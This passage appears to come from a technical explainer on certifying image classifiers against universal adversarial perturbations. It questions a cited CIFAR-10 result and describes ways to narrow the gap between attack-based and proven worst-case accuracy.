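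A more serious problem is that the dataset label is probably wrong. Zeng and colleagues label these results as CIFAR-10, but the clean accuracies at 16/255 are between 98.6% and 99.0%. That is implausibly high for a small network on CIFAR-10, especially one trained with IBP, which reaches 48.94% in the results for CITRUS. An undefended CIFAR-10 network that loses less than half a point at 16/255 would also contradict Shafahi and colleagues, who reduced one to 9.2% at half that budget. Another experiment in the same paper certifies 0% for a PGD-trained version of this architecture on CIFAR-10 at 3/255, which is hard to reconcile with 30.7% at 16/255. All the figures would be ordinary for handwritten digits. The comparison still shows how loose the bounds can be, but it is not reliable evidence about CIFAR-10 defences.

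### Narrowing the gap between attack and proof

When a universal attack leaves accuracy at 90% and the best proof guarantees 1%, a tester has several ways to estimate where the true worst-case accuracy lies between them.

The option that needs the least computation is to test the pattern that the integer program returns. This pattern leaves the fewest images provably correct, and the tester can add it to the images and run the real network on them. If accuracy drops sharply, the tester has found a strong attack that the gradient search missed. If accuracy barely changes, the linear bounds are far too loose for that pattern, although another pattern may still lower accuracy. In both cases, the pattern is a sensible extra starting point for the gradient attack.

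Accuracy under strong per-image attacks gives a rough lower estimate of accuracy under any universal perturbation. It doesn't prove a lower bound, because those attacks can also miss harmful perturbations. For the PGD-trained network of Shafahi and colleagues, this estimate narrows the plausible range from 0–86% to about 46–86%. For their universally trained network, the lower end is only about 17%, so the claim of 91.8% depends much more on the quality of the universal attack.

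A tester can also repeat the proof with a tighter verifier or larger groups of images. If the bound rises, as it did from 17% to 39% in the RACoon experiments, the earlier bound was low because the verifier was too loose. If the bound stays the same, the cause is still unknown, because the tighter verifier may also be too loose.

Finally, the tester can lower the budget until the proof succeeds. A defender who can prove only near-zero accuracy at 8/255 may be able to prove 60% at 1/255. Publishing both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack at several budgets shows readers how much of the claim is proven at each budget and how much depends on attacks having failed.
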